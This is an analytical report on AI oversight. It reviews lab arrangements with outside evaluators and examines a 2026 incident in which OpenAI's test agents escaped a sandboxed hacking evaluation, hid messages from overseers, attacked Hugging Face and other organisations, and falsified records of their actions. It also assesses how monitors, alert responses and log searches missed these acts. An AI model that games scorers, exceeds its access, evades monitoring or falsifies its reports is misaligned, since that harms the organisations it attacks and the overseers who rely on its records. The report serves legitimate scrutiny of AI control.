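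A company that controls publication can also bias the public record without editing any reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the company's own report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. But if companies can veto reviews, readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical or just the ones companies were willing to release.

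Anthropic has since loosened its terms. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Access on those terms should be enough to reach both verdicts on a missed failure, provided it includes the old monitor and its settings.

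The arrangement remains voluntary, and some evaluators are less independent than others. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that might lose other contracts has a reason to soften its verdict, and readers of its report could not tell whether it had.

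## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on its production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (26 August 2026) gives enough dates to apply the review procedure to a real failure.

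### An internal evaluation

The agents were running in an internal OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The research environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. According to Greenblatt, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend for production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use.

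The evaluation also gave agents an unusual reason to misbehave. Its 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked.

This incident is therefore a poor guide to how often deployed agents attack outsiders. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the same kind of task with the instructions and software of a real product, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The monitoring failures are much more relevant to deployed agents, because a company can also leave some deployed workloads unmonitored, and its staff also have to decide whether an alert justifies stopping a run.

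### The warnings in order

OpenAI had designed the environment's controls partly to restrict outbound traffic and make models' network activity visible. When an agent reached another company's servers, these controls clearly should have stopped or revealed it.

On 12 May, agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service. By 26 May some had obtained forbidden internet access, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the access. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team reported this, or to whom.

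On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the internal service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI took the service offline only after it failed on 4 July.

That outage led to another alert on 5 July. This time responders found that agents had held administrator-level control of the service for about nine days. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC agents were on the internet again. OpenAI says in a separate post that the message board and its significance weren't apparent to the leaders handling the 5 July alert. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier,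 and the internal team had seen it in May.

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI reports no alert in those three days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned different behaviour, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

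| Signal | Response | Place of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: staff notice messages between agents and forbidden internet access | The activity continued | Seen by people, but not effectively escalated |
| 27 June: security alert | Responders investigated and let the run continue | Seen by people and dismissed |
| 5 July: alert after the outage | Responders removed the agents' access, but not the cause of their behaviour | Found too late to prevent the June compromise, and only partly understood |
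| 11–13 July: no alert | None | Workload not covered by chain-of-thought monitors |
| 19 July: security alert | Responders stopped the runs and found the link to Hugging Face | Found too late, eight days after the first breach |

The June alert came 14 days before the breach, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped at that point. OpenAI doesn't explain why staff let the run continue. They may have done so because, in a test of hacking, signs of hacking look like the assigned work. Reviewers of a customer's agent could face the same difficulty if, for example, the customer uses the agent to test its own network.

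OpenAI has since changed its default response to the most severe alerts. Responders who are paged should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have stopped the run on 27 June, because the activity was real, but only if the system had rated the alert severe enough to page someone.

The lack of alerts during the attack has a different cause. OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding agents rather than research runs like these. The monitoring had also missed a warning sign during training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their normal tools weren't working, and were sometimes rewarded for it. No monitor was checking for this behavior, so OpenAI measured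 the trend only after the incident, by searching stored reasoning that had been available earlier.

The installed monitoring gave two useful warnings before the breach but didn't detect the breach itself. Whether it was reasonable to rely on that monitoring depends on the date. In early May, OpenAI could have argued that a sealed environment made closer monitoring unnecessary. By 7 July it knew that agents had taken control of a service inside that environment, so restarting the evaluations without chain-of-thought monitoring is much harder to defend.

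OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It doesn't report how many other alerts its responders handled in those weeks, so outsiders can't judge how much the June alert stood out.

### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have detected the agents' early activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

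OpenAI makes this claim in a single sentence and doesn't describe a backtest. It doesn't say which version of the monitor it means, which runs the monitor read or when the monitor would have paged staff. It also doesn't say whether engineers had adjusted the monitor after studying the incident. OpenAI did use hindsight to improve recall of this kind of behaviour in its reviews of old transcripts. If that work also shaped the monitor, the incident isn't a fair test of it.

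OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate either. This is a serious gap, because the evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents and many of them were trying to cheat. If the monitor had paged staff about 1% of 20,000 runs, they would have received 200 pages, which would have taken 100 hours to review at 30 minutes each. Staff could have had to work through dozens of pages before reaching the one that mattered.

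OpenAI doesn't name anyone who checked the claim. METR and Redwood's investigators didn't see the technical report before publication, and confirming its claims wasn't part of their agreement. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate "key findings", but OpenAI doesn't say whether this claim was one of them.

The dates suggest what the monitor would have had to recognise. Agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so a page more than a day earlier must have come before 04:38 on 10 July. The agents shared their first trove of working Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 that morning. The page would therefore have concerned earlier behaviour, such as unauthorised internet access or messages between agents. (If OpenAI counts the breach from the first command an agent ran on a Hugging Face server, at 16:07 on 11 July, the credentials could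 have triggered the page instead.)

Responders had already seen agents using the message board on 27 June and had let the run continue. Paging them about similar behaviour on 9 July would have prevented the attack only if they had reacted differently. OpenAI's new rule on pausing may therefore matter as much as its new monitor.

The monitor would plausibly have at least flagged the agents, because they often wrote in their reasoning that their actions were outside the task. This is good evidence about the research model involved but weaker evidence about newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which has more control over what it writes.

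OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, Auto-Review, a safeguard in its products that can block a coding agent's actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions Auto-Review would have blocked.

The other claim is that OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. Hacking is the assigned task in ExploitGym, so the safeguards would presumably also have flagged agents that kept to it. They might have prevented the attack by blocking the whole evaluation, but they couldn't have shown which agents were breaking the rules.

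### The METR and Redwood investigation

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, of METR, investigated the agents' behaviour. They spent six days on site, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their evidence changed greatly between visits.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more. Staff had found all of these by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, and the result suggested that the transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

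OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that used the main board. Some were already in the earlier set, so the investigators now had about 1,300. They repeated their test, and their software found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely agent behind another six. If all 99 matches are right, the set included the writers of about 95% to 99.8% of messages (95% interval). Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity.

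This was a well-designed check, and without it the investigators might have published an account based on less than a third of the evidence. But the messages came from the same board that OpenAI had used to select the transcripts, so the check couldn't reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators looked for other channels separately and concluded that these probably carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

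#### AI agents that read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The software searched the full set 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face, and rated each relevant passage from 1 to 5. Other agents then studied the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

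The investigators describe these agents as "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators were relying on a model to judge copies of itself. They didn't notice it lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

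People checked as many of the results as they could by hand, but this was difficult because short extracts made little sense without their context. The investigators tested some of the software more formally, including the part that estimated when each action happened. The transcripts didn't record these times, so the software estimated them from clues such as a clock reading in a tool's output. To test it, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so estimates of unknown times may be less accurate.

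These checks support the account of who wrote which message and when, but the investigators have much less evidence about what the 12 searches missed. For example, the search for agents that considered alerting a human produced 10 results, of which three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone. The investigators could estimate that search's precision by reading its results, but they report no recall for it. The claim that agents very rarely considered warning people is therefore less certain than the claim that about 1,200 of them used the board.

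The investigators also report limits unrelated to AI. They couldn't collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

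### Falsified transcripts and unaffected logs

The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate such records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements seem to conflict, since the falsified transcripts came from OpenAI.

There are two ways to reconcile them. OpenAI's monitors may read a separate record that the agents couldn't influence. Or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the system had saved it, and the investigators found no successful change of that kind either. In that case, some entries could still have been false when the system saved them.

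Neither OpenAI nor the investigators say which record the monitors use. The investigators guess that if OpenAI had used an AI model to check for cheating, the model would have read transcripts like theirs. If the monitors read those transcripts too, OpenAI's statement is true only in the sense that nobody altered the saved log, and misleading about what the monitors would have seen. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the 96 transcripts with the records its monitors receive.

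The falsification the investigators found probably did little harm to their work, because it consisted of small, obvious tests and the agents' preparations were still visible in the transcripts. OpenAI adds that the models described their attempts at deception very openly in their reasoning, where a chain-of-thought monitor could detect them.

But 96 is a minimum. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification, and the later search specifically for it still missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The investigators can't rule out changes that left no trace, although they would have expected to see some intermediate cases first. Their evidence stops on 13 July, six days before agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's own systems.

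### Searching 50 petabytes for similar cases

The number of known cases grew as OpenAI searched its records. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the company had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by 26 September.

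Some of these cases may be minor. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* notes that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe OpenAI had identified.

The search covers about 50 petabytes of records. That would be 100 billion transcripts at 500 kilobytes each, the size used in the worked example. People can't read even a small fraction of that, so software has to select the records that staff examine. The search costs more than US$500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. At that rate, 90 days would cost over $45 million. OpenAI expected the work to take months, so the totals from early October may well have risen by December 2026.

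In the best-known case from the search, which involved Australia's Medicare statistics portal, an agent was refused access by one route and tried another. Bot Mutiny dates the access to June. OpenAI had notified four Australian government bodies by 26 September, and the notifications reported in Australia date from that month. If these dates are right, the Australian authorities learned of the access two to four months after it happened.

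In a second Australian case, nearly all of the delay in informing the government came before OpenAI knew about the incident. In June, agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September, at least 91 days later, and informed the state government after a 48-hour review. A company that deleted its records after 60 days would probably never have discovered the access.

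Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an attack by its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the attack for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees are right, OpenAI may have found more incidents than it has disclosed.

Further cases emerged on 25 September. OpenAI said that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, and researchers reported other previously undisclosed activity (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). In August, OpenAI had reported that the Hugging Face incident had not affected its customers' data. That may still be true, but its agents' activity as a whole did affect customer data.

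### How anyone could know what the search misses

The reported totals don't show how many incidents OpenAI has overlooked. To interpret them, outsiders would first need to know how much of the 50 petabytes the software has searched. Any incidents it missed in those records will probably stay undiscovered, but it may still find others in the records it hasn't reached. The Guardian attributed the late discovery in New South Wales to the volume of data, which suggests that the software hadn't reached those records earlier.

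OpenAI could then measure the search's recall on the incident it knows best, the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part. If the search flagged 630 of them without using names or addresses specific to that attack, its recall would be 90% for similar behaviour. Its recall might still be much lower for a single agent that quietly entered a government website.

Intrusions discovered by other organisations would provide more varied cases. Suppose these organisations found 20 intrusions in their own logs before OpenAI notified them, and OpenAI's search had already flagged 15 of these. The search's recall would be about 75%. If the search had flagged 100 intrusions in all, the estimated total would be 133, with a 95% interval of about 113 to 188. The true total could be higher if outsiders and OpenAI's software tend to detect the same conspicuous intrusions.

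This calculation requires OpenAI to disclose whether its search had already flagged each case that outsiders reported first. The wiki attack wouldn't count if staff had learned of it in some other way. The cases that researchers reported on 25 September could count if OpenAI published the dates of its own flags.

OpenAI could also start from records that don't depend on what an agent wrote. It could use network logs to list every run that contacted an outside system, and staff could read a random sample of the listed runs that the search had not flagged. As with the monitor in the worked example, finding no incidents in the sample could only rule out frequent misses.

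For METR and Redwood's first visits, OpenAI staff searched for signs of intrusion steps they already knew about, and the resulting transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A search of 50 petabytes for known signs could also miss relevant activity. If one of OpenAI's own models reads the records, it may excuse the same behaviour that the agents excused, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did when the investigators used it. Running a different company's model on part of the data would help to test for this.

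Evidence of actions that OpenAI never recorded is most likely to be in the logs of the organisations the agents entered. OpenAI can notify only the organisations it has already identified, but it could help the others by publishing the internet addresses its test agents used, so that anyone could check their own logs. This would find only some of the remaining cases, because agents sometimes reached their targets through other companies' servers.
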